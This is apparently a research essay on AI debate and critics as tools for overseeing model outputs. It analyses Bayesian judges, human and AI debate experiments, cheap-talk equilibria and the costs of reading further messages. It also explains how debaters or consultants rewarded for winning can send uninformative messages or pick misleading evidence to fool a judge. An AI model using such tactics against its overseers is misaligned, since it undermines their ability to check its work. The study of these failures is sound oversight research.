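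Experiments with equal assignment yield many wrong answers, so they measure t and f efficiently, and the developer can then insert the p and costs of the real task into the calculation. Experiments with open protocols measure p itself and use the model's own mistakes. But if 4% of answers are wrong, 1,000 questions contain only 40 errors, which is enough to estimate a catch rate near 80% to within about twelve points either way.

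### The cost of a mistaken prior

Suppose a programmer has had an error rate of 4% on simple tasks and moves to harder ones, where the rate is 20%. The judge still believes that p = 0.04. When the thorough critic objects, the judge calculates the probability of an error as

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 0.032/0.080 = 40%

and accepts the program. The true probability is 0.16/0.20 = 80%. The judge ignores every objection and is wrong 20% of the time. A judge with the correct prior would follow the critic and be wrong only 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 8% of the time. The mistaken prior therefore forgoes a 12-point cut in error, although the critic is excellent and the judge applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

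The opposite mistake, overestimating p, raises the error rate much less here. A judge who believes that p = 0.20 when it is 0.04 acts on every objection and is wrong 5.6% of the time instead of 4%. Many mistakes don't change the verdicts at all, because the judge's estimate only has to be on the same side of 0.059 and 0.826 as the true value. A judge whose estimate is between those two thresholds follows this critic, so one who believes that p = 0.10 when it is 0.50 gives the same verdicts as one who knows p.

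The judge can also detect the mistake without learning which programs were wrong. At p = 0.04 the critic should object to 8% of programs, but it objects to 20%. The expected share of objections is pt + (1 − p)f, so

p = (share of objections − f)/(t − f) = (0.20 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.20

This works only if t and f are the same on the harder tasks. If the critic is more prone to false alarms on those tasks, the judge will mistake the critic's errors for the programmer's.

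### Judges who start from different beliefs

An opinion about the subject can mislead a judge in the same way. A judge with a false opinion has a mistaken prior, but may still weigh the messages correctly. If so, the Bayesian model predicts that a given debate will push all judges in the same direction, whatever they believed at the start. It also predicts that judges will change their answers more readily when they hold them less firmly, and that a group that starts with more wrong answers will have more to gain from an informative debate.

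Two studies can be compared. Carro and colleagues first asked participants for a general belief, such as whether anyone had built a working supersonic aircraft. They then asked which of two specific statements was true, for example whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. Next, 92 people read a debate on the same statements and answered again. Of these, 47 held the correct general belief and 45 a mistaken one. Another 80 people questioned a consultant instead.

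In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold firm views. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The participants judged specific claims true or false, for example that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

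The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: correct general belief | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| Carro and colleagues: mistaken general belief | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

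In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy across both debate groups rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase, though neither group's rise was significant by itself. The group with the mistaken belief gained 24 percentage points and the other group 9, because the first group had more errors to correct. Converted into people, the percentages mean that debate corrected 13 of the first group's 36 wrong answers and 6 of the other group's 18, about a third in each case. The larger gain is therefore not evidence that debate works better on people with false beliefs. Two people in each group gave up a right answer.

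Rahman and colleagues report that final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, though the second difference is not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by almost the same amount in the two groups, 6.9 and 7.0 points. This fits the Bayesian model, because the groups started with nearly equal error rates. Evidently, a person's general view of COVID-19 did little to predict whether they would misjudge a particular claim.

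The gap between 15.2 and 4.7 arises because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. A Bayes-optimal judge could not lose accuracy by listening to a consultant, but these judges found it hard to tell good advice from bad. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 75% of sessions if the consultant was right and in 51% if the consultant was wrong. Judges were thus only about 1.5 times as likely to switch when the consultant was right, which supports Khan's worry about one-sided arguments. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards debate, because all the debate judges had already taken part in consultancy and the experimenters had picked them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning.

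A judge's starting confidence tests the model more directly, because an unsure judge has a p near one half, where a message is worth most. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, judges whose first answer was wrong corrected it 61.5% of the time if their confidence had been low, 50.0% if moderate and 33.3% if strong. The published rates imply that accuracy rose by about 20 points at low confidence, 11 at moderate and 1 at strong. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference was only 3.8 to 4.6 points and was not significant.

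### AI judges with induced beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges and wrote the general belief into each model's standing instructions. Each judge assessed 198 debates with a correct belief and 198 with a mistaken one. The table again shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the debate.

| AI judge | Correct belief induced | Mistaken belief induced |
|---|---|---|
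| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Debate moved both groups towards the truth for the last three models, as the Bayesian model predicts. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved towards whichever belief the experimenters had given them. Claude Sonnet 4's shifts were too small to be significant here, but the same pattern appeared in all seven of the study's experiments with panels of AI judges.

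This looks like biased updating, because if both versions of GPT-5.2 gave each argument the same weight, they could move apart only if the debates happened to mislead on the very claims that the misinformed version had got right. The design also allows a more innocent explanation, in which the judge reasons correctly from a false belief. The debaters had to argue from the general belief behind their statement. A judge convinced that supersonic aircraft do not exist might at first pick the correct statement about the flight ban without seeing what it implies, then switch to the wrong one when the debate makes the implication plain. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

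Without induced beliefs, the five models were already right about 85% to 93% of the time, so the debate had little error to remove. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right after 67.7% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and after 27.3% when that argument came second. An opinion about the subject can't explain that gap, so this model was misreading the evidence.

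Induced beliefs do not always lower accuracy. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, including sceptics. With these personas, it judged 77% to 79% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70% without one. The persona probably changed how the model read the arguments as well as its starting beliefs.

### Strong beliefs and biased updating

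For human judges, these studies cannot separate a strong prior from biased updating. Suppose one judge gives the true statement odds of 1 to 4 and reads a debate that favours it by a factor of 4. Another judge starts at 1 to 2 but treats the same debate as favouring the statement only by a factor of 2. Both end at even odds, although the first updated correctly from a mistaken prior and the second started closer to the truth but underrated the evidence. The tendency of confident judges to keep their wrong answers is equally ambiguous, because people who feel sure may also read opposing arguments less fairly.

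Probabilities stated before and after the debate would distinguish the two judges, since dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the factor each judge used. Both studies instead asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and these ratings are not probabilities. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, low confidence meant a rating below 40, but someone who gave their own answer less than a 40% chance of being right would have chosen the other one. Even true probabilities would leave some doubt about whether a judge updated correctly, because a sceptic who discounts a debater's quotation from a health agency may be updating correctly from a belief that the agency is unreliable.

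The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can correct a mistaken prior by telling the judge the base rate, or by counting objections as above. Neither remedy helps a judge who gives arguments the wrong weight, and such a judge may well make the same mistake in the next round.

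## What makes an argument informative when debaters want to win

A judge who knows p exactly must still know how the messages depend on the truth. A critic's catch rate and false alarm rate depend on what the critic knows, what it can show the judge, and what it gains by objecting.

### Stance and content

A critique has a stance (the critic objects or agrees) and content, such as an input on which the calendar program fails. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded their critic for votes against the proposer, so it never has a reason to agree. If it objects to every program, then t = f = 1, and a Bayes-optimal judge can learn only from the content.

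A judge who misunderstands the critic's motive can do worse than with no critic. Suppose the judge still believes that the critic objects to 80% of wrong programs and 20% of right ones. At p = 0.3, this judge rejects every program and is wrong 70% of the time, compared with 30% without the critic.

A critic that is rewarded for being right, and is free to agree, can also tell the judge about suspicions it can't prove. Suppose the thorough critic (t = 0.8, f = 0.05) can support half of its correct objections with a failing input that the judge can run.

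| What the judge reads | If the program is wrong | If the program is right |
|---|---|---|
| Objection with a failing input | 40% | 0% |
| Objection without one | 40% | 5% |
| Agreement | 20% | 95% |

At p = 0.3, a judge who reads these messages is wrong 9.5% of the time. If the same critic objects to everything, the judge can't tell the second row from the third and is wrong 18% of the time. The checkable content removes 12 of the original 30 percentage points of error, and an honest stance removes another 8.5. The judge therefore learns nothing from what a critic knows but cannot show if the critic only wants to win. Allowing the critic to agree doesn't help if it gains only from rejections, because it will never agree.

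### When messages cost nothing

Chen and colleagues state this worry as a theorem about two debaters who defend opposite answers. Each debater cares only about getting the judge to choose its answer. A debater can send any message without penalty, whatever the truth is, which economists call cheap talk.

Suppose both debaters write the same kinds of messages whichever answer is right. The judge can learn nothing from the messages and may as well ignore them. If the judge ignores them, neither debater can gain by writing something different. Nobody has a reason to change, so this is a Nash equilibrium, known as a babbling equilibrium.

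In the theorem, the judge chooses a rule for reaching verdicts, and the debaters are then assumed to settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge. The lowest error the judge can guarantee equals the error without debate. The judge can guarantee that error by ignoring every message, but no rule guarantees a lower one. Under any rule, a debater's chance of winning depends on the messages and not on the truth, so the debaters can play the same way whatever the truth is and reveal nothing.

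This result describes the worst equilibrium, so competitive debate may still help the judge, but the debaters' wish to win does not guarantee any improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Khan and colleagues, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, found settings in which competitive debate did inform the judge, and explain that the debaters in those settings reached a better equilibrium.

If both debaters have the same information, however, the model has no better equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a debater's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium, and here the game is identical whichever answer is right. The judge must therefore choose the first debater's answer equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. When competitive debates have helped judges, it was probably because one debater knew something the other did not, or because true claims were easier to support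 than false ones.

### Rewarding information instead of victory

Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative debate that rewards each debater for the mutual information between its message and the truth, given what the judge has already read. They correctly state that this can never leave a Bayes-optimal judge worse off than no debate. They also state that the judge's error is strictly lower whenever the messages carry positive mutual information, but this is false.

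The original calendar critic, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, is a counterexample even if a second debater adds nothing. When it reviews the better programmer's work (p = 0.1), its message provides about 0.10 bits of information about whether the program is correct. But the judge still accepts every program and is wrong 10% of the time, just as it would be without the critic.

The mistake is in a step of the proof that accounts for messages that raise the likelier verdict's chance of being correct, but not for messages that lower it. Here, silence raises that chance from 90% to 97%, but an objection lowers it to 69%, and the two effects cancel out on average. Another result in the same paper, about debaters who seek consensus, uses the right condition. Discarding their disagreements raises the judge's error if those disagreements would sometimes have overturned the verdict. The claim about collaborative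 debate likewise needs the condition that messages sometimes change the verdict.

The theory also compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate, which favours collaborative debate. And a developer could give the proposed reward only on questions whose answers are already known. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues instead asked existing models to collaborate by supplying missing evidence, conceding correct points, looking for flaws in their own claims and stating their confidence. A program checked that quotations matched the source.

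The task was to detect mistakes in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of problem: writing mathematics exercises to a specification, checking facts against evidence, and deciding whether questions were answerable. The main measure was the F2 score, which combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of objections that are justified and gives more weight to the first. In tests repeated ten times on four pairings of models, collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate and 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking debate, in which a stronger model often gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one.

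F2 does not count wrong verdicts, but Chen and colleagues also report F1, which weights the two components equally. Together, F1 and F2 determine how many mistakes of each kind the judge made. The table shows these mistakes per 100 faulty responses, averaged over the three tasks. The results come from a single run in which GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the debaters, and Llama-3.1-70B was the other debater.

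| | F2 | Faults missed | Sound responses flagged | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.2 | 12.0 | 46.7 | 58.7 |
| Collaborative debate | 86.3 | 5.4 | 53.3 | 58.7 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 85.0 | 7.7 | 50.2 | 57.9 |
| Competitive debate | 56.4 | 45.5 | 24.3 | 69.8 |

Collaborative debate raised F2 by four points but didn't reduce the number of wrong verdicts. It halved the missed faults and added an equal number of false alarms, which is an improvement only if missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. Competitive debate did worse on both F2 and the number of wrong verdicts. One of its debaters always had to argue that the response was sound, and the judge missed nearly half of the faults.

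Part of the difference comes from the design, because collaborative debaters skipped the debate when their first answers agreed, while competitive debaters argued about every response. Letting competitive debaters skip too raised their scores, but the scores stayed below those of collaborative debaters. On responses where the two models first disagreed, an independent rater found that competitive transcripts had the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence. Competitive debate also got worse with more rounds, while collaborative debate hardly changed.

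### When the judge can check the evidence

In cheap talk, a debater can say anything, regardless of the truth. When the evidence is an input that makes a program fail, debaters can still hide it, but they can't fake it because the judge can run the program on that input.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied decision makers who receive such evidence from people with a stake in the decision. They found that a decision maker who understands the parties' aims and knows enough about the subject may not need competition. Suppose the judge knows that the proposer of the calendar program has run a standard test and can show the log. A proposer whose program passed would show it, so a sceptical judge treats a missing log as a failure.

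This scepticism requires the judge to know that the log exists. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough either when judges lack such knowledge or sophistication. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for knowledge and sophistication. If the calendar program failed the test, the critic wants the judge to see the log, and if it passed, the proposer does, so the judge sees it either way and only has to read it.

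Opposed interests also make silence more informative. Suppose a critic finds a failing input for 80% of wrong programs and never for right ones. If it wants to win, it reveals every failing input it finds, so with a prior error probability of p = 0.3, its silence lowers the probability of an error to about 8%. If the critic is friendly to the proposer and reveals only a quarter of the failing inputs it finds, its silence lowers that probability only to about 26%.

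*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. In Shin's model, hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which the arbitrator uses to decide whom to believe when neither side proves its case.

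In a simplified example, a program is equally likely to be right or wrong. The critic can prove an error in 80% of wrong programs, and the proposer can prove correctness for 30% of right ones. If neither offers a proof, the program is probably right, because the critic would usually have found an error if there were one. The judge should therefore accept it, and is wrong 10% of the time overall. A lone investigator who discovers the truth 55% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, has to guess in the other cases and is wrong 22.5% of the time. In this example, debate's advantage disappears if both parties are equally likely to find proof, because silence is then equally likely whether the program is right or wrong.

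### When debaters choose what to test

Debaters may also choose which evidence to create. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) models parties who choose tests with public results, such as clinical trials. The parties start without private information, choose simultaneously and pay nothing for the tests, and none can obscure the others' results with useless messages. Competition reveals as much as the available tests allow if three conditions hold: the parties have access to the same tests, any one of them can add whatever information the group could produce, and their interests are strictly opposed.

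Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reached a similar conclusion for parties who run separate tests with errors that are independent given the truth. If there are only two possible states, such as right and wrong, and the parties have opposed interests, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium unless no party cares what the judge believes.

Suppose the critic of the calendar program can design a test but must publish the result. At p = 0.3, it picks a test that flags every wrong program and just under three-sevenths of the right ones. Slightly more than half of the flagged programs are wrong, so the judge rejects them all, and the critic wins nearly 60% of the time. The test barely helps the judge, who is still wrong about 30% of the time. But the proposer can answer with a conclusive test, after which the judge accepts every right program and the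 proposer wins 70% of the time.

By running a conclusive test, either side can guarantee itself the result it would get under full disclosure. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that in equilibrium. Ravindran and Cui prove that if any doubt remained, one side could improve its result with a suitably extreme test, so no equilibrium leaves any doubt.

The debaters in this model want the same thing as those in Chen and colleagues' competitive model, but the judge learns everything here and may learn nothing there, because the debaters can send different kinds of messages. Learning everything depends on conclusive tests that the judge can understand, and a developer with such tests might hardly need a debate. Ravindran and Cui show that competition can even reduce the information revealed when the parties have only a very limited set of tests.

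Competition can also fail to reveal information if each party can test only its own product. In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies sell drugs that each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work. A company that reveals how well its own drug works loses most of the first group to its rival, and its market share falls from 25% to 20%. So neither company reveals anything, although each would have a 34% share if both did. If each could test the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. By the same logic, a debater who can examine the opponent's answer may reveal more than one who can only defend their own.

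Costs weaken the case further. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing checkable information is costly, each sender may reveal less because others might reveal it. An extra sender can then leave the receiver worse off. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also assumed costly evidence. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, an inquisitorial court averages a sample, and neither method is always better.

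Checkable evidence may also be uninformative if both sides have plenty of it. Heckett and Conitzer imagine two economists, one arguing that raising the minimum wage helps productivity and the other that it harms it. A politician asks each for four historical examples. Both can always find four, so the examples don't help the politician tell who is right. But suppose the side that is right has 32 examples to choose from and the other side has 8. The politician could announce in advance a random ranking of all possible examples and favour whoever submits the highest-ranked one. If each economist submits a single example, the side that is right wins 32 times out of 40, or 80% of the time.

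The ranking can be unrelated to the merits of the examples, because it only measures how much choice each side had. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the error of such rules is roughly inversely proportional to the ratio between the two sides' numbers of arguments. The error can fall much faster if each debater knows what the other could say. These results require a judge who commits to the rule beforehand and can verify whatever the debaters submit.

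### Optimal debaters and four cells of an image

An experiment published in August 2026 tested selective evidence by extending the pixel game of Irving and colleagues. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed only four to the judge, a small neural network. In consultancy, one agent named a class, such as the digit 7, and picked the four cells that best supported it. In debate, an opponent picked two of the four to lower the judge's confidence in that class. The agents were search procedures that calculated their best moves against the judge. They could choose which cells to show but not alter them.

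Some judges learned from randomly chosen cells and were then frozen. Others trained on the games and could learn how the agents chose cells. The table shows accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In two-turn debate, the first agent picked two cells and then the opponent picked two, while in four-turn debate they alternated.

| | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|
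| Frozen judge's accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| First agent's accuracy, with a frozen judge | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Trained judge's accuracy, without seeing the first agent's answer | 95.8% | 92.3% | 85.2% |
| Trained judge's accuracy, after seeing that answer | 94.4% | 93.3% | 88.9% |

A frozen judge uses the wrong likelihoods because it treats deliberately chosen cells as if they were random. The consultant can exploit this by finding the rare combinations that make a false answer look right. On all six sets of images, the first agent named the correct class more often in debate than in consultancy, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. Much of this gain seems to come from the opponent spoiling misleading selections. Averaging the frozen judge's output over every possible choice of four cells, without debate, did about as well.

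The advantage largely disappeared once the judges learned how the agents chose cells. On MNIST, trained judges did best under consultancy and worst in four-turn debate, whether or not they saw the first agent's answer. The judge saw four cells in every case, so these results don't show whether more evidence helps. In debate, an opponent who wanted to lower the judge's confidence chose two of the four cells. Moving from two turns to four changed only the order in which the agents chose them. The experimenters had no clear explanation for the lower accuracy with four turns, though their search considered only six candidate cells at each turn in that version.

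The consultant also seldom gained by lying, because genuine pixels usually support the true digit best. Consultancy may lack this advantage elsewhere. The judge's task is harder when the consultant must defend an assigned wrong answer, as in some of the earlier studies.

Knowing who chose each cell helped the judge. When the experimenters shuffled the cells to hide this information, the accuracy of judges who did not see the first agent's answer fell from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn debate and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn debate. A cell's likelihood ratio depends on whether the first agent or the opponent picked it, as well as on its pixels.

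One scoring rule also led to uninformative play, even though nobody could forge evidence. Under this rule, the opponent named a digit too, and each side wanted the judge to rate its own digit higher. When both named the same digit, neither could gain from any choice of cells. In two-turn debate, the accuracy of judges who did not see the named digits fell to 58.4%, close to the 60.6% that a frozen judge achieved with random cells. The first agent still named the right digit 93.8% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose to 87.8% when the opponent had to wait until all the cells were visible before naming a digit.

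The experimenters also let the agents attach a 0 or 1 of their choice to each cell they revealed. These symbols had no fixed meaning and, unlike the cells, were not evidence about the image. They made little difference to the judge's accuracy in two-turn debate, which was 71.9% with the symbols and 71.7% without them on a modified set of clothing images, and 45.4% with them and 45.9% without them on photographs of animals and vehicles. The agents mostly used the symbols to repeat the first agent's answer, which the judge in this version could already see.

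## Rounds that bring independent evidence

Suppose that in each round a new critic examines the calendar program by a different method and sends one message declaring it right or wrong. Each critic is mistaken with probability 0.3, whether the program is right or wrong. We assume their mistakes are independent given the truth, so we leave aside shared blind spots and arguments that matter only in combination.

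### The error after up to five messages

A declaration against the program multiplies the odds of an error by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and a declaration in its favour divides them by 7/3. One of each cancels out, so the judge only needs to know how many more critics are against the program than for it. If k is this lead, then

posterior odds of an error = p/(1 − p) × (7/3)^k

A judge who would otherwise accept the program should reject it when these odds exceed 1, that is, when

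k > ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(7/3)

At p = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero, so the majority decides. At p = 0.1 it is 2.197/0.847, or about 2.6, so critics against the program must outnumber those for it by at least three. In Turing's units, the prior is −9.5 decibans and each message against the program adds 3.7, so it takes three messages to outweigh the prior.

| Messages | Error from v = 0.5 | Error from v = 0.1 | Critics who must be against the program for a judge at p = 0.1 to reject it |
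|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | – |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.100 | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.090 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.083 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.075 | 4 of 5 |

From even odds, the first critic cuts the judge's error to 0.3. The second either confirms the verdict or contradicts it, which returns the judge to even odds. Both critics are wrong 9% of the time, and they disagree 42% of the time, when the judge's guess is wrong half the time, so the error is still 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. A third critic breaks the ties, and the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. A fourth critic again leaves the error unchanged because it can only create ties, and a fifth lowers the error by breaking them.

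At p = 0.1, the first two messages cannot change the verdict, because that takes a lead of at least three against the program. Three critics unanimously declare against 34.3% of wrong programs and 2.7% of right ones, so the error after three messages is 0.1 × 0.657 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.090. With four messages, all four must be against the program, since a split of three to one gives a lead of only two. With five, a split of four to one is enough. The five messages reduce the error by 0, 0, 0.010, 0.007 and 0.008 in turn, so the gains do not fall steadily even after the third message.

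### Returns that start late

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing, unlike most goods, whose first unit is worth the most. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this to the decision maker having finitely many actions. Each action is best over a range of beliefs, and a little information may not move the decision maker out of that range. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that free information never does harm, so unless it is useless, its returns must increase somewhere. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, note that the original proof assumed a finite number of states and of possible signals. They regard this as a serious restriction, but it fits a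 judge who hears "right" or "wrong" about an answer that is either right or wrong.

Because returns are delayed, a developer can prevent more wrong verdicts by concentrating a budget on some programs than by spreading it evenly. Suppose there are 1,000 programs with p = 0.1 and enough money for 1,000 messages. One message for each program changes no verdict. Eight messages for each of 125 programs prevent between five and six wrong verdicts, although the other 875 programs get no scrutiny. Frazier and Powell found the same effect in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, which studies how to choose the best of several alternatives. When many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally.

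Whether returns start late also depends on how we measure the amount of information. In Whitmeyer's main result, the amount is the expected movement of beliefs, for instance the mutual information, and the decision maker receives it in its most useful form. The value then has diminishing returns, and even the first small amount has some value. At p = 0.1, for example, one message from the table carries 0.044 bits and changes no verdict. A critic that proves the error in 10% of wrong programs, and never objects to a right one, provides only 0.034 bits but reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.09, as much as three messages from the table do together. When the information instead comes in its least useful form, Whitmeyer finds that the first small amount almost always has no value. A judge in a debate does not choose the form, but a confident judge should prefer an occasional proof to a steady supply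 of weak opinions, even when the opinions contain more information.

Whether returns diminish also depends on the loss. Under logarithmic loss, each further message from the table is never worth more in expectation than the one before, because independent critics partly repeat one another when they are right. At p = 0.1, the first message is worth 0.044 bits and the second 0.041. Diminishing returns are not guaranteed under squared error, another common way to score probabilities. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) gives conditions under which returns do diminish, for example when someone estimates an unknown proportion from repeated yes-or-no observations and starts from a standard kind of prior. But when the answer is either right or wrong and p = 0.1, the first message lowers the expected squared error by 0.0058 and the second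 lowers it by a further 0.0071.

### The long run

The starting point matters much less after many messages. After 21 messages, the judge's error is 2.6% from v = 0.5 and 1.5% from v = 0.1. After 41 messages, both errors are about a seventh as large, at 0.36% and 0.21%.

A short calculation explains the common rate. For every possible sequence of messages, the judge's error is the smaller of two probabilities: that the answer is wrong and this sequence arrives, and that the answer is right and it arrives. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product. Adding up these square roots over all sequences gives

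error ≤ √(p(1 − p)) × ρⁿ, with ρ = 2√(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.917

The prior appears only in the factor in front. Each message multiplies the bound by 0.917, and −ln 0.917 = 0.087 nats per message is the Chernoff rate, after the statistician Herman Chernoff. If a critic has a different catch rate and false alarm rate, ρ is the smallest value of

t^s f^(1 − s) + (1 − t)^s (1 − f)^(1 − s)

for s between 0 and 1. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove that the loss from having n messages instead of the truth eventually shrinks like ρⁿ/√n, whatever the prior and the costs of the two mistakes. (Their exact constants exclude evidence that moves the log-odds in equal steps, as ours does, but the rate is the same.)

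The prior instead determines how long the judge must wait before the evidence takes over. If the starting verdict is mistaken, each message moves the log-odds towards the truth by (1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) on average, where ε is the probability that the message is mistaken. The number of messages needed to overturn the verdict is therefore roughly

n ≈ ln((1 − v)/v) / [(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)]

For ε = 0.3, the judge needs 6 or 7 messages at v = 0.1, 14 at v = 0.01 and 20 at v = 0.001. Each tenfold drop in v therefore adds only about seven messages. Weaker messages increase the number much more. If each critic is mistaken 40% of the time rather than 30%, the judge needs about 27 messages at v = 0.1.

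The Chernoff rate also settles some comparisons that a single message leaves open. With one message at p = 0.5, the thorough critic (t = 0.8, f = 0.05) was worth more than the cautious one (t = 0.5, f = 0). If the judge instead hears several independent critics of one type, each cautious critic halves the remaining error, while each thorough critic eventually cuts it by about 37%. The cautious type becomes the better choice from the sixth message on. Moscarini and Smith prove that almost any two sources of imperfect evidence have such a long-run ranking, and that all decision makers eventually agree on it, although the number of messages this takes depends on their priors and how bad each kind of error is for them. These results depend heavily on the messages being independent, because six cautious critics that share a method will all miss a bug that the method cannot detect.

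### Paying for each message

Messages take the judge's time, so suppose that reading one is as bad as c wrong verdicts. If c = 0.01, reading a hundred messages is as bad as one wrong verdict.

Moscarini and Smith consider a buyer who must order all the messages in advance. When messages are cheap, the best number to order grows logarithmically as the price falls. For the messages in the table, a tenfold drop in price adds roughly 25 messages. The buyer needs fewer messages when each is more informative.

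A judge who reads messages one at a time can do better by stopping once the case is clear. *Applications. Markov Models* sets out this problem for two hypotheses. The judge has already paid for past messages and cannot recover the money, so only the current posterior q matters. Let V(q) be the lowest expected loss from here on, including the cost of future messages. Then

V(q) = min{ min(q, 1 − q), c + E[V(q′)] }

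where q′ is the posterior after the next message. The first term is the loss from stopping now, and the second is the loss from reading one more message and then acting as well as possible.

The best policy has two thresholds. V is concave, equals zero when the judge is certain, and never exceeds the loss from stopping. If stopping is best at q = 0.04, concavity means it is also best at every smaller q. Likewise, if stopping is best at some high q, it is also best at every larger q. So the judge accepts the answer when q falls to a lower threshold, rejects it when q rises to an upper one, and otherwise keeps reading. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

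The thresholds below are for the messages in the table and apply when all mistakes are equally bad. The last three columns apply to a judge who starts from even odds.

| Cost per message | Keep reading while q is between | Lead at which the judge stops | Wrong verdicts | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% and 95% | 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 0.02 | 11% and 89% | 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 |
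| 0.05 | 26% and 74% | 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 |

The judge in the middle row reads 6.4 messages on average. A judge who had to request a fixed number of messages would need 11 to 13 to be as accurate. The difference comes from the easy cases, in which the first three critics agree.

Raising the loss from a wrong decision has the same effect as lowering the loss from each message. QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules*, a lecture from an online economics course, sets a loss of 1.25 for each observation and raises the loss from a wrong decision from 25 to 100, so that the decision maker will take more observations. With our messages, that change would move the stopping point from a lead of two to a lead of four.

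A judge at p = 0.1 should accept without reading if c = 0.02, because 10% is below the lower threshold. If c = 0.01, the judge should start reading, although the first two messages cannot change the verdict. If the first message is in the program's favour, the probability of an error falls to 4.5% and the judge accepts. Otherwise the judge reads on until the critics in favour lead by one or those against lead by seven. This takes 3.1 messages on average and reduces wrong verdicts from 10% to 4.4%. Including the cost of reading, the expected loss falls from 0.100 to 0.075.

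### How far ahead to look

Solving for the thresholds takes some work. A simpler rule is to read another message only if the expected benefit of that message alone justifies reading it. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) used such a rule to decide when an AI agent should consult a critic. The system can't calculate the value of a critique directly, so it consults the critic when the agent's probabilities are spread over many actions or nearly tied between the best two. On a benchmark of household tasks, success rose from 24.6% to 78.3%, while the system used about as many tokens as a standard agent without a critic. The agent also trained on its own successful attempts, so the rule for calling the critic explains only part of the gain.

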